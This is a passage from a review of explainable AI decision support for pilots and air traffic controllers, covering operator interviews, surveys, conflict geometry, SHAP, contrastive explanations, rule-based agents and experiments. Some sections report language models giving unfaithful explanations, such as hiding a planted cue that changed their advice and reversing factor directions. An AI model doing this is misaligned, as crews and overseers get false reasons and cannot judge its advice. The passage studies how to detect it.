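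The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) is developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which suggests alternate airports in an emergency. In interviews reported in *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024), pilots were concerned that they might not understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them would take too much mental effort. An explanation can help pilots understand a result but also add to the effort of interpreting it.

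DLR has since asked 21 commercial pilots how much they need to know about the AI, after they had flown with another assistant in a simulator. The trial took place in autumn 2025 as part of the EU's JARVIS project. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes the trial but gives no results.

Pilots' associations put more weight on explanation than the individual pilots did. In a joint position paper, the European and international pilots' associations call for transparent and explainable systems and want humans to keep full control and accountability (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). An association has to think about accident investigations and its members' legal position, which a pilot describing a working day may not mention.

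### EASA's survey on ethics

EASA has surveyed a larger group, though not specifically about explanations. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 aviation professionals to a survey that closed in January 2024. They rated eight hypothetical uses of AI from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The average across all three ratings was 4.4, slightly above the neutral midpoint. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. EASA called the combined figure "acceptance" when it announced the results in September 2025. In total, 171 respondents (74%) rejected at least one of the uses.

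In the case closest to AI advice, a system warns the pilots that an approach is going wrong and automatically starts a go-around that they can override. Half of respondents would accept this and 34% would not. EASA asked the objectors what would change their minds and sorted their answers into 330 points. Only 21 of these concerned explainability, compared with 49 about human oversight and 35 about accountability.

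Explanations may still be important. A go-around leaves no time to read one, and EASA counted some remarks about transparency under other headings. Also, not all respondents were operators. About 80% worked in technical areas of the industry and 17% for national authorities, so the ratings included those of engineers and regulators who may never have worked in a cockpit.

The answers on responsibility are harder to reconcile with current rules. Asked about a controller working with an AI system, 34% of respondents held the organisation deploying it primarily responsible, and 13% the person using it. For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%. EASA's concept paper, by contrast, expects no change in who is accountable when an AI system only advises.

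### From a comment to a written requirement

A design team has to turn comments such as "pilots want to understand the AI" into something engineers can build and test. DLR's team began by interviewing experts, consulting the research literature and writing down the main ideas for IPAS. It then described specific situations, such as a cargo fire that forces a diversion, including what triggers the system, what the crew does and how the situation ends. Next, pilots thought aloud while using a simple clickable mock-up with simulated AI results. Simulating the AI in this way is called the Wizard of Oz method, because a hidden person stands in for the AI.

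Based on this work, DLR decided to show pilots selected pieces of the AI's calculation and let them use their own expertise to work out the reason for its advice. *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit* (Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies, 2024) calls these pieces interpretation cues and derives four requirements for them from a study with airline pilots. The approach depends on pilots drawing the right conclusion from the cues, which the team would have to test.

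The CODA team grouped the controllers' comments into themes and wrote requirements for each theme. It prioritised comments that recurred, that concerned safety or authority, or that it could act on in the prototype. A single expert's remark was enough if it exposed a dangerous ambiguity, such as doubt over who was handling a task.

The crossing aircraft can illustrate the last step. Suppose a controller asks for a "Why?" button. That is a proposed solution, so the team has to find out what lies behind it. It turns out that the controller would have turned the eastbound aircraft, and wants to know before speaking to the pilot whether that would have been a mistake. The answer is the third aircraft, and how close the turn would bring the two. The UK controllers' complaint about Hawk adds a condition, which is that the display should not mark aircraft that make no difference. A first draft might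 read:

> When the controller selects a rejected alternative, the system shall mark every aircraft that the alternative would bring within 5 nautical miles of the aircraft being moved, and no others, and shall show the predicted closest distance for each. The marks shall appear within one second and shall not cover other aircraft's labels.

Engineers can check this against recorded traffic, and the team can ask controllers in a simulator what is wrong with the turn. The one-second limit is a guess, which the team should correct using the simulator results. A more serious fault is that the draft makes the system show that the turn would be unsafe, when the system may have rejected it for another reason, such as extra distance. EXP-17, EASA's objective on validity, would require the real reason. The team should therefore add that the system must display the factor that led it to reject the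 alternative, even if that factor was not separation.

Designers then take the revised requirement back to operators, preferably with a prototype to try. After a simulator study of diversions, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Beyond Recommendations*) asked the 32 pilots what they had used the system for and what was wrong with it. Such questions can reveal uses that neither the pilots nor the designers had foreseen.

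### What interviews cannot settle

The samples are too small to show how common an opinion is. Even if the eight controllers in the study by Fennedy and colleagues had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for an opinion held by six of them would run from about 35% to 97% of all controllers. The difference between six controllers and four could easily be chance. None of these groups was a random sample. CODA's experts were all instructors at one institution, and Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that these experts may be more open to advanced automation than most.

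The participants also had to predict how they would behave with systems they had never used, sometimes in situations they had never been in. One first officer in the diversion study had 3,180 flight hours and had never diverted. A controller imagining a conflict at a desk has time to be curious about the AI's reasons, and may overestimate how much of an explanation they would read when their sector is full.

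Operators also cannot report mistakes they don't notice. If a plausible explanation persuades a controller to accept bad advice, the controller will probably say the explanation was helpful. When Zhang, Liu and Hußmann asked the pilots in their study whether they had difficulty monitoring today's automation, the pilots reported no problems, and the question irritated some of them. The researchers advise interpreting those answers with care, because much other research has found that people become complacent when they monitor automation.

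## How prototypes compute and display explanations

One controller asked for a "Why?" button, but designers must choose how to generate the answer, and each method gives the operator different information. Software can calculate what the traffic will do, measure which inputs changed a model's output, or compare the proposal with an alternative. Designers can also build the agent so that its own records contain the reasons.

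### Consequences from geometry

A controller can judge a proposal partly by what happens with and without it. For the two crossing aircraft, this takes only school geometry. Suppose the eastbound aircraft is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and the northbound one is 44, and both fly 8 miles a minute (480 knots). After t minutes they have 40 − 8t and 44 − 8t miles to go, with negative values once they have passed the point. The tracks meet at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance d between the aircraft:

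d² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

This is smallest when 8t lies halfway between 40 and 44, so 8t = 42 and t = 5.25 minutes, or 5 minutes 15 seconds. The eastbound aircraft is then 2 miles past the crossing point and the northbound one 2 miles short of it:

d = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 miles

The required separation is 5 miles. When two aircraft fly at equal speeds on tracks that cross at right angles, their closest distance equals the difference between their distances to go, divided by √2. That difference must therefore grow from 4 miles to 5√2, or about 7.07. The northbound aircraft must fall back by 3.07 miles, which at 8 miles a minute is a delay of about 23 seconds. The controller could get the same separation by immediately slowing that aircraft to about 446 knots.

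A display could show both results, 2.8 miles without the delay and 5 with it. The software can calculate these figures without access to the AI model, so it can check advice from any source, including the controller's own plan. But the figures depend on the forecast. If the northbound aircraft flies 10 knots faster than expected, the closest distance falls from 5 miles to about 4.4, so a real system would advise a longer delay. The controller also can't tell from the figures why the AI chose a delay over another safe solution.

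### The solution-space diagram

A solution-space diagram applies the same calculation to every heading and speed an aircraft could fly, and marks the safe ones. It relies on "velocity obstacles", which aviation adopted from robotics, according to *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025). *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) shows how to construct one in three steps.

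The software first finds every relative velocity that would bring the two aircraft within 5 miles of each other. Relative velocity is one aircraft's motion as seen from the other, and the unsafe values form a wedge pointing at the other aircraft. The crossing aircraft start 59.5 miles apart, so the wedge extends 4.8 degrees to each side (the angle whose sine is 5/59.5). The software then shifts the wedge by the other aircraft's velocity, which converts relative velocities into ones the controller can instruct. Finally, it removes speeds that the controlled aircraft cannot fly, leaving a ring of possible velocities with the unsafe zones marked.

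For the northbound aircraft, suppose there is also a third aircraft 20 miles behind the eastbound one, at the same level and speed. At 480 knots, the diagram would contain this information:

| Heading of the northbound aircraft | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 25° left | Safe, behind both |
| 10° to 25° left | Too close to the third aircraft |
| 4° to 10° left | Safe, between the two |
| 4° left to 15° right | Too close to the eastbound aircraft |
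| More than 15° right | Safe, ahead of both |

A controller would see at once that a small left turn works, but that the gap is less than six degrees wide. The controller still chooses the heading, and the diagram could also show whether a heading proposed by an AI system is safe.

It has several weaknesses. Nunes and colleagues point out that it leaves out altitude, so it cannot show when a climb would be simpler. It also covers only the turn that avoids the conflict, not the turn back to the route. The original version did not show how soon separation would be lost, although designers can use colours for that. Van Paassen (2013), in *Visualization of Pairwise Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, adds that controllers have trouble telling which aircraft causes which blocked zone. The right-hand column of the table above provides that information.

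Controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, have used a display of this kind, called LORD, since March 2024. LORD builds on research by TU Delft. According to TU Delft (2024), the centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but left controllers to work out the solutions.

Researchers have since turned the diagram into a planning method. In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) describe an algorithm that searches the safe regions for a route with several turning points. Its fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector, quick enough for a controller to explore "what if" questions without waiting. Anyone can trace the search step by step, which they call intrinsic interpretability. They treat whether controllers understand the routes as a separate question, which they did not test.

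Nunes and colleagues instead gave the diagram to a neural network as an image of 128 by 64 pixels. The controller and the model then use the same picture, but the controller still can't see how the model derives its advice from it.

### Dividing a prediction among its causes

Geometry cannot explain a prediction that depends on many different things, such as how long an arriving aircraft will have to wait. Feature attribution divides the prediction among the model's inputs, or features. The most popular method, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The contribution of feature i is

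φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's prediction when it knows only the features in S, so the last bracket is the change when i joins them. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, the formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes.

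Suppose a model predicts a delay of 4 minutes on a normal day, 10 with bad weather alone, 8 with a long queue alone, and 18 with both. There are only two orders to consider:

| Order | Weather adds | Queue adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weather first | 10 − 4 = 6 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
| Queue first | 18 − 8 = 10 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Average | 8 | 6 |

The parts add up to the prediction: 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 minutes. A display could show them as a bar chart, but an operator could easily misread it. In clear weather, the aircraft would wait 10 minutes less, because the delay with the queue alone is 8 minutes. An operator who saw "Weather: 8 minutes" could think it would wait only 8 minutes less. The two figures differ because weather and queue together add 4 minutes more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits those 4 minutes equally between them.

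The result also depends on the baseline. At an airport where bad weather is normal, an engineer might set the baseline at 10 minutes instead of 4. Weather would then contribute nothing and the queue 8 minutes, even though the aircraft and prediction are the same. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some versions of the method are sensitive to arbitrary baselines. An operator would need to know the baseline to interpret the bars.

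The number of predictions to compare doubles with each added feature and reaches 131,072 with seventeen, so software usually works from a sample. It also has to fill in the features left out of each prediction, typically with values from past data, which may create situations that never occur. LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP with LIME on a model that predicts loan defaults. The two methods largely agreed on the ten most important features, but not on their order.

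For conflict advice, the obvious features are the other aircraft. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) used SHAP to highlight the aircraft that most influenced an agent's decision. In the crossing example, this method might highlight the third aircraft. The controller would learn that it affected the advice, but not how close a different turn would bring it. Attribution is probably more useful for finding an input that should have had no influence, which is more often an engineer's job than a controller's.

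### Answering "why not the other option?"

The interviewed controllers mostly wanted to know why the system had not chosen their own solution. Philosophers and psychologists have long thought that most questions involve a comparison like this. The psychologist Denis Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), held that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". A contrastive explanation compares the system's proposal, which researchers call the fact, with the alternative, which they call the foil.

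A planner that scores its options can produce such answers directly. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for a ship collision avoidance system that adds up seven penalties for each possible route, including penalties for collision risk, breaches of the rules of the sea and changes of speed or course. The prototype finds the penalties that are lower for the proposed route than for the alternative, picks the one with the largest difference and puts it into a prepared sentence. It replaces the abstract penalty with something a navigator can use, such as the closest distance to the other ship.

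The same method would work for the crossing aircraft. If the controller asked why the northbound aircraft should wait rather than the eastbound one, the system would compare the two plans. The eastbound aircraft is 4 miles nearer the crossing point, so it would have to lose those 4 miles and another 7.07, which takes 83 seconds. Both plans give 5 miles of separation but differ in the delay, so the answer would be "Delaying the eastbound aircraft would take 83 seconds instead of 23." If the controller asked about turning the northbound aircraft 15 degrees left instead, the answer would be the third aircraft. A fixed list of reasons might include both facts, but the controller would have to work out which one mattered.

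This kind of answer is one-sided, however, because the prototype includes only the criteria on which its proposal is better. It would never show that the rejected route saves fuel, which a controller also needs to know when deciding whether to overrule the system. Designers could add one line giving the alternative's largest advantage.

Jose and colleagues showed their prototype to four experienced ship's officers, who watched recordings of four encounters and could pause and rewind them. The officers found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject its proposals. They also indicated that the explanations could slow their reactions. One officer ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four rejected the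 proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a different manoeuvre. The prototype could not explain why the planner had not proposed that option, because the planner had never evaluated it.

A learned model may have no separate costs to compare. *TalkToAgent* (2025) instead simulates the alternative and compares the outcomes. It can also simulate a vaguer request, such as a more cautious strategy. Another approach is to change the situation until the advice changes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about a possible future trial, gives the example of a turn that would have been unnecessary if another aircraft had been 5 miles further away. For the crossing aircraft, the system could report that it would not have proposed a delay if the northbound aircraft had been 3.1 miles further back.

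Such statements, called counterfactual explanations, are harder to produce for agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied them only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. In a smart-home study with 17 participants, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (*From Facts to Foils*, 2025) found that people preferred a plain statement of the cause when time was short and a counterfactual when they wanted to solve a problem. In aviation, a plain cause may therefore suit a late conflict and a counterfactual a diversion, though the participants were not pilots or controllers.

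### An agent built to be readable

Designers can build an agent whose decisions people can follow, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is building one called Mallard. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rules-based planner for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has parallel lanes 7 miles apart. Aircraft stay within a mile of the centre of their lane, so two aircraft in the outer lanes remain at least 5 miles apart.

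Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic, allowing for wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. It classifies any conflict it finds into one of 36 types, based on the aircraft's vertical movements, relative headings and relative speeds. Controllers helped write a ranked list of solutions for each type. Mallard tries the first solution on the list and simulates the whole sector again. If that creates a new conflict, it tries to solve that one too, making up to three changes in a row. If this fails, it goes back and tries the next solution on the list. If nothing works, it sends both aircraft to free levels and alerts the controllers.

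The plans are also readable. Each step consists of a condition that triggers it, an instruction, and a condition that shows it is complete. One step might read "when the aircraft are more than 5 miles apart laterally, resume the route". Mallard also records which conflict led to which solution, so a controller can trace an instruction back to the conflict that prompted it.

The true reason may still disappoint the controller. Mallard stops at the first safe plan it finds, and its general list ranks a descent above a climb. If the descent works, the answer to "why not a climb?" is that Mallard never tried one. The controller might be more satisfied if a system compared the two afterwards and reported that the climb would have used more fuel, but fuel would not have been the reason for the choice. The ranking also needs justification, which has to come from the experts who wrote it.

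Kent and colleagues propose two displays. The detailed one, for training and checking the agent, lets controllers replay a conflict step by step. The one for live traffic shows planned routes, upcoming instructions and suggested solutions, and shows the reasoning only if a controller asks for it. This matches what the interviewed controllers wanted, but the team has not yet tested how either display affects them.

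Bluebird also has an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is harder to explain. Its network has only about 8,320 parameters, but the case study still calls it opaque and lists its explanation methods as "under investigation". One candidate is the agent's estimate of its future reward, since a sudden drop could serve as a warning. But a low estimate does not mean that aircraft are about to lose separation, and controllers would have to learn how to interpret it.

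Hamm tried several ways of explaining a conflict-resolution agent of this type. Besides the maps of influential aircraft, Hamm used heatmaps to show which action the agent would choose in different situations. A third version split the agent into parts for following the route and avoiding conflicts, with readable rules deciding which part was in control. A controller could then be certain that the agent was avoiding a conflict, but not why it had chosen a particular turn. In a test with 26 people from industry and research, the explanations improved understanding.

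A simpler prototype shows how an added explanation can mislead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes an agent trained to steer one aircraft across a 40-mile-wide square of airspace, around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the agent could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right or keep it straight. A bar chart shows how strongly a small change in each input would affect the agent's estimate of its future reward. Near the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's position were the tallest, and the paper concludes that the agent was concentrating on avoiding it.

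That conclusion is plausible, but the zone was always in the same place. The agent therefore could not learn how to respond if the zone moved, which is what those bars measure. It may have avoided the zone just by learning which positions of its own aircraft led to a penalty. The team could test this by moving the zone and seeing whether the agent goes around it.

Mallard's records are more trustworthy than such a chart because they are part of how it decides. But Mallard depends on fixed lanes, can only use manoeuvres from its library, and may not cope with very dense traffic. An agent that learns by trial and error is less constrained. Readability also does not guarantee good controlling, as Procter and colleagues found with Hawk, another of Bluebird's rule-based agents.

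UK controllers who walked through examples of Mallard's logic said that it broadly resembled their own, and Mallard resolved simple conflicts in early tests. Bluebird also has qualified assessors grade its agents on the exercises it sets trainee controllers (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Mallard's walkthroughs and Mehmeti and colleagues' charts show only that such explanations are feasible. Neither team has tested whether they help controllers reject bad advice.

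### Text in layers

An operator may have five seconds or five minutes to take in an explanation. HAIKU's designers used construal level theory to decide how much to show. According to this psychological theory, people think about distant events abstractly and about near ones in concrete detail. McDermott and Folds had used it to arrange military information in six levels, from a ten-second summary to a full record that takes over an hour to study.

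Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, reduced these to four for the runway sequencing assistant at Alicante:

| Level | What the controller sees | When | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before and during the shift | Under 5 seconds |
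| 2 | The new sequence and the main reason for it | During the shift | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | All the data that led to the change | During the shift | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of every change in the session | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The controller opens level 2 by pointing at an aircraft's number in the sequence and level 3 by clicking on it. After early sessions with controllers, the team removed levels that the controllers did not need. The controllers also wanted to adjust the amount of detail to the traffic, since at busy times they might need only the new sequence and a few words. The reading times are design figures, and ten seconds is a long time for a tower controller to spend reading.

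For the crossing aircraft, level 2 might read "Northbound: slow to 446 knots, passes 5 miles behind eastbound". Level 3 could add the third aircraft and the rejected alternatives, and level 4 a replay. The level 2 message is short, but it gives an aircraft, a speed and a distance because a controller with a conflict five minutes away needs these details to act. "Optimising traffic flow" would be just as quick to read but too abstract to be useful. Designers who apply the theory need to distinguish brevity from abstraction.

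Fixed rules generate the assistant's text. Kirwan describes the assistant as using a neural network, but Venditti and colleagues describe a learned model, built from decision trees, that predicts when each arrival will land. An optimiser then finds the order that frees the runway soonest. The standard message gives the "expected time to use the runway" and, after a change, the aircraft's new position. This tells the controller what the system has decided but little about why. If the change happened because an arrival sped up, the controller needs to be told that.

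### Checking that an explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if the reader finds it convincing. EASA's objective EXP-17 requires valid explanations but does not specify how to check them. Software can introduce errors when it estimates the influence of each input and when it turns those estimates into words.

The second step is riskier when a language model writes the text. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the four main factors behind a credit decision, each with its direction. They told it to avoid jargon and numbers and made its output repeatable. In the case they audited, the text still reversed the direction of three of the four factors, describing some that had lowered the risk as raising it. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and the model had only 2.7 billion parameters. Still, the case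 shows that careful instructions are not enough, and Pratama and Tseng conclude that someone has to check the model's text.

More capable models also make such mistakes, to varying degrees. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions on credit, work and education. Certain input values tended to trigger plausible but false statements from some models. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups received less accurate explanations. Using a more faithful model removed that difference. In aviation, a model might similarly explain ordinary crossings correctly but make errors when the wind is unusual.

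Fluent aviation language is not evidence of sound reasoning. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine models acting as controllers. Eight of them sounded more like a real controller when given a sample transcript, but their decisions did not score any better.

Software can check a text against the figures behind it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP results. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) adds checks that the baseline, the contributions and any remainder add up to the prediction, and that every number has a source. In the delay example, "weather added 8 minutes and the queue 6" passes because 4 + 8 + 6 = 18, while "weather added 10 minutes and the queue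 8" fails because the total would be 22.

Those checks assume that the figures describe the model correctly. To test that, engineers change the inputs and see whether the output changes by the amounts the figures give. The results depend on which inputs they change. If they remove only the weather, the predicted delay falls by 10 minutes, which matches the rejected figure of 10 rather than SHAP's 8. If they remove only the queue, the rejected figure of 8 is again more accurate than SHAP's 6. If they remove both, the delay falls by 14 minutes, which is the sum of SHAP's figures, whereas the rejected figures add up to 18. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds the same problem with established measures, which can rank two explanations in opposite orders. An applicant who claims that an explanation is faithful should therefore state which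 test it passed.

When a language model explains its own advice, there is no table of figures to check the explanation against, but researchers can test it by planting a misleading cue. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) describes tests that add a suggested answer to the question. If the suggestion changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. For a model that advises crews on diversions, testers could add a note that the airline prefers a certain airport. If the model then switches its advice to that airport but mentions only the weather in its explanation, the crew is getting a false reason.

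Having another language model grade the text does not replace such tests. *SCOPE* (2026), which detects errors when pilots repeat instructions back to controllers, used two language models to rate its explanations for completeness, accuracy and conciseness. These models were given the radio messages, the verdict and the explanation, so they could assess whether the explanation fitted the messages but not what had led the system to its verdict.

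Sentence templates, like those in the ship and runway prototypes, avoid the writing problem because software only fills in the blanks. They can still contain the wrong factor, and even a correct factor can mislead. For example, "Weather: 8 minutes" is faithful by SHAP's definition, but a controller may wrongly expect to save 8 minutes when the sky clears.

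## Experiments that compare explained and unexplained advice

Explanations are meant to expose errors, so the most useful experiments would compare how often operators accept wrong advice with and without an explanation. Aviation researchers have instead mostly recorded measures such as opinions, trust or brain activity.

### Three displays of the same solution

The EU-funded project ARTIMATION tested conflict advice with controllers in Toulouse in July 2022. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, each a set of aircraft tracks, and scores them on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many instructions the controller has to give. It then keeps mostly the best, alters and combines them, and repeats until it has a good solution.

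*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of displaying the algorithm's solution. The bare solution, which the team called the "black box", showed the new tracks, the instructions in order and the closest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. The storyboard showed where the aircraft would be after each instruction. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" for a controller who did not act straight away.

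For the two crossing aircraft, the bare display might show a small left turn for the northbound one and how close it would come to the eastbound one. The heat map would add a narrow green strip between the eastbound aircraft and the third one behind it. Even the "black box" display gave controllers the margin, which is one of the most useful parts of an explanation, so the experiment compared a little explanation with a lot.

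The first results came from nine experts with more than ten years' experience each. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these were the averages:

| Statement | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
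| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use this tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

Eight of the nine experts preferred the solution without an explanation, mainly because it let them decide faster. One said that "ATCOs have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". The experts also disliked the clutter and the red areas, since red on a controller's screen means that immediate action is needed.

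Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations nevertheless increased trust and situation awareness. The figures hardly support this, because with nine people a difference of 0.33 in the average is three points in total, which a single controller could produce. The two rows about the reason for the advice are more informative. The heat map and storyboard were meant to explain that reason, but the experts did not feel they understood it any better with these aids.

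The full experiment in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) had 11 experts and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. Each person saw every display in three scenarios, the first as a warm-up.

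The whole group found the bare solution significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001). All 11 experts and six of the students preferred it, while three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, so the small advantage that the first nine experts had given the explanations was not confirmed.

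The interviews suggest why the explanations were not very informative. Experienced controllers said they sometimes intervene with several aircraft to avoid penalising one flight too heavily, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. They were also unsure what criteria it used. The heat map showed which routes the algorithm had tried, but not how it had scored them. A short note that the solution needed the fewest instructions would have shown the controllers where the algorithm's priorities differed from their own.

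### Charts of what causes a delay

ARTIMATION also built a tool that predicts take-off delays. Its charts used SHAP, LIME or the DALEX toolkit to show how much each factor contributed to a prediction. Red bars showed factors that increased the delay, green bars showed those that reduced it, and a blue bar showed the total. According to CORDIS, nine participants evaluated the tool without live or simulated traffic.

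Controllers preferred the DALEX version and found it more usable, but Fennedy and colleagues report that all three drew criticism for failing to convey the "operational relevance" of the factors. A chart can be right about the model and still be of no use to a controller. For example, a controller may want to know when an aircraft will be ready and whether to give its place in the queue to another, but a chart that attributes eight minutes of delay to the weather shows neither.

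This is a problem for studies that compare explanation methods with one another, because they can identify the best of three charts even if operators need no chart, or need one that shows different information.

### Less mental effort with the heat map

The ARTIMATION team kept analysing its results after the project ended, according to CORDIS's *Catching up with ARTIMATION*. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compares only the bare solution and the heat map, and focuses on brain activity. Its 11 experts and 10 students match the earlier participants in age, sex and occupation, so it is apparently a new analysis of the same experiment.

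The participants wore a headset with eight electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Theta waves at the front of the head tend to become stronger with mental effort, and alpha waves further back tend to become weaker. The team therefore measured workload as a ratio:

workload = theta activity (frontal) / alpha activity (parietal)

This ratio was lower with the heat map than with the bare solution (p = 0.034). The display accounted for only 1.6% of the total variation in the ratio, because the ratio differed far more between people than between displays. It accounted for about 22% of the variation within individuals, a figure calculated from the sums of squares in the paper. After a warm-up, each participant completed one measured scenario with each display.

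It is unclear whether the lower effort was a good thing. The heat map may have made the solution easier to judge, or controllers may have seen a green area and stopped checking. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations. They suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but the experiment did not test this.

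The questionnaire results are harder to accept. Cartocci and colleagues report that participants were more willing to use the system with the heat map (p = 0.048). Their measure combined two questions, on whether participants liked the interface and whether they would like to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues used the same two questions and found that the bare solution was significantly more acceptable. The test that Cartocci's team used shows that scores differed between the displays but not which display scored higher, so it cannot resolve the contradiction. The first nine experts gave the bare solution higher averages on both questions, and all the experts favoured it in the interviews. Until someone rechecks the team's published data, the claim that the heat map made controllers more willing to use the system should carry little weight.

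### Novices and experts

Students were more willing than experts to use the system (p = 0.002) and expected it to help their work more (p < 0.001). They were more positive about both displays, so these results do not show that novices benefit more from explanations. The heat map's effect on mental effort was about the same in the two groups (p = 0.939 for the difference), but with 21 people, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

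The groups also differed by almost twenty years in average age, and most of the experts were instructors. The experts' reactions may reflect their generation or their teaching as much as their skill.

The interviews suggest that experts compared the system's solution with their own and assumed theirs was better. Students gave both equal weight, and more often doubted their own solution when the system proposed a different one. Students are therefore probably more likely than experts to accept a wrong proposal, with or without an explanation. Two controllers also warned that trainees who used such tools too early might copy the system's strategy before developing their own.

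### More trust and less checking

TAPAS, another EU-funded project, built explanations for traffic flow management and for conflict resolution. Controllers tried them for a week at different levels of automation and traffic. The project's own assessment, published on CORDIS, reports "impressive user acceptance". Fennedy and colleagues point out that TAPAS checked its prototypes against a list of usability requirements and, unlike ARTIMATION, did not set out to compare different forms of explanation. Its results therefore cannot show how much of the acceptance was due to the explanations. The project did find that making explanations more exhaustive eventually stops adding value because they become too complex.

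*A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI* (Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a tool that predicts which runway exit a landing aircraft will take and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. Twelve participants used it in 67 trials involving unusual situations. The more transparent they thought the tool was, the more they trusted it, even when its predictions were poor. Their mental load and complacency increased as well.

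Trust followed the explanation instead of the accuracy, which is the opposite of trust calibration. One weakness of this evidence is that participants rated transparency themselves, and those who already trusted the tool may have rated it as more transparent. The increase in mental load conflicts with the reduction that Cartocci's team measured, although a list of factors and a coloured map may demand different amounts of effort.

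An older NASA experiment found a similar pattern with pilots. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground staff who divert aircraft in trouble. Each pilot handled six aircraft in each of six scenarios, for a total of 432 diversions. Pilots saw the system's recommended airport and runway alone, with the probability of landing at the first attempt, or with both that probability and the reasons behind it. In all three versions, they could look up the data the system had used.

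When the system explained more, the pilots trusted it more and followed its recommendations more often. They also checked the weather and the approach charts less and looked at fewer alternatives, although they checked more when the risk was high. Sadler and colleagues see the results as confirming that transparency is important in helping people rely on automation.

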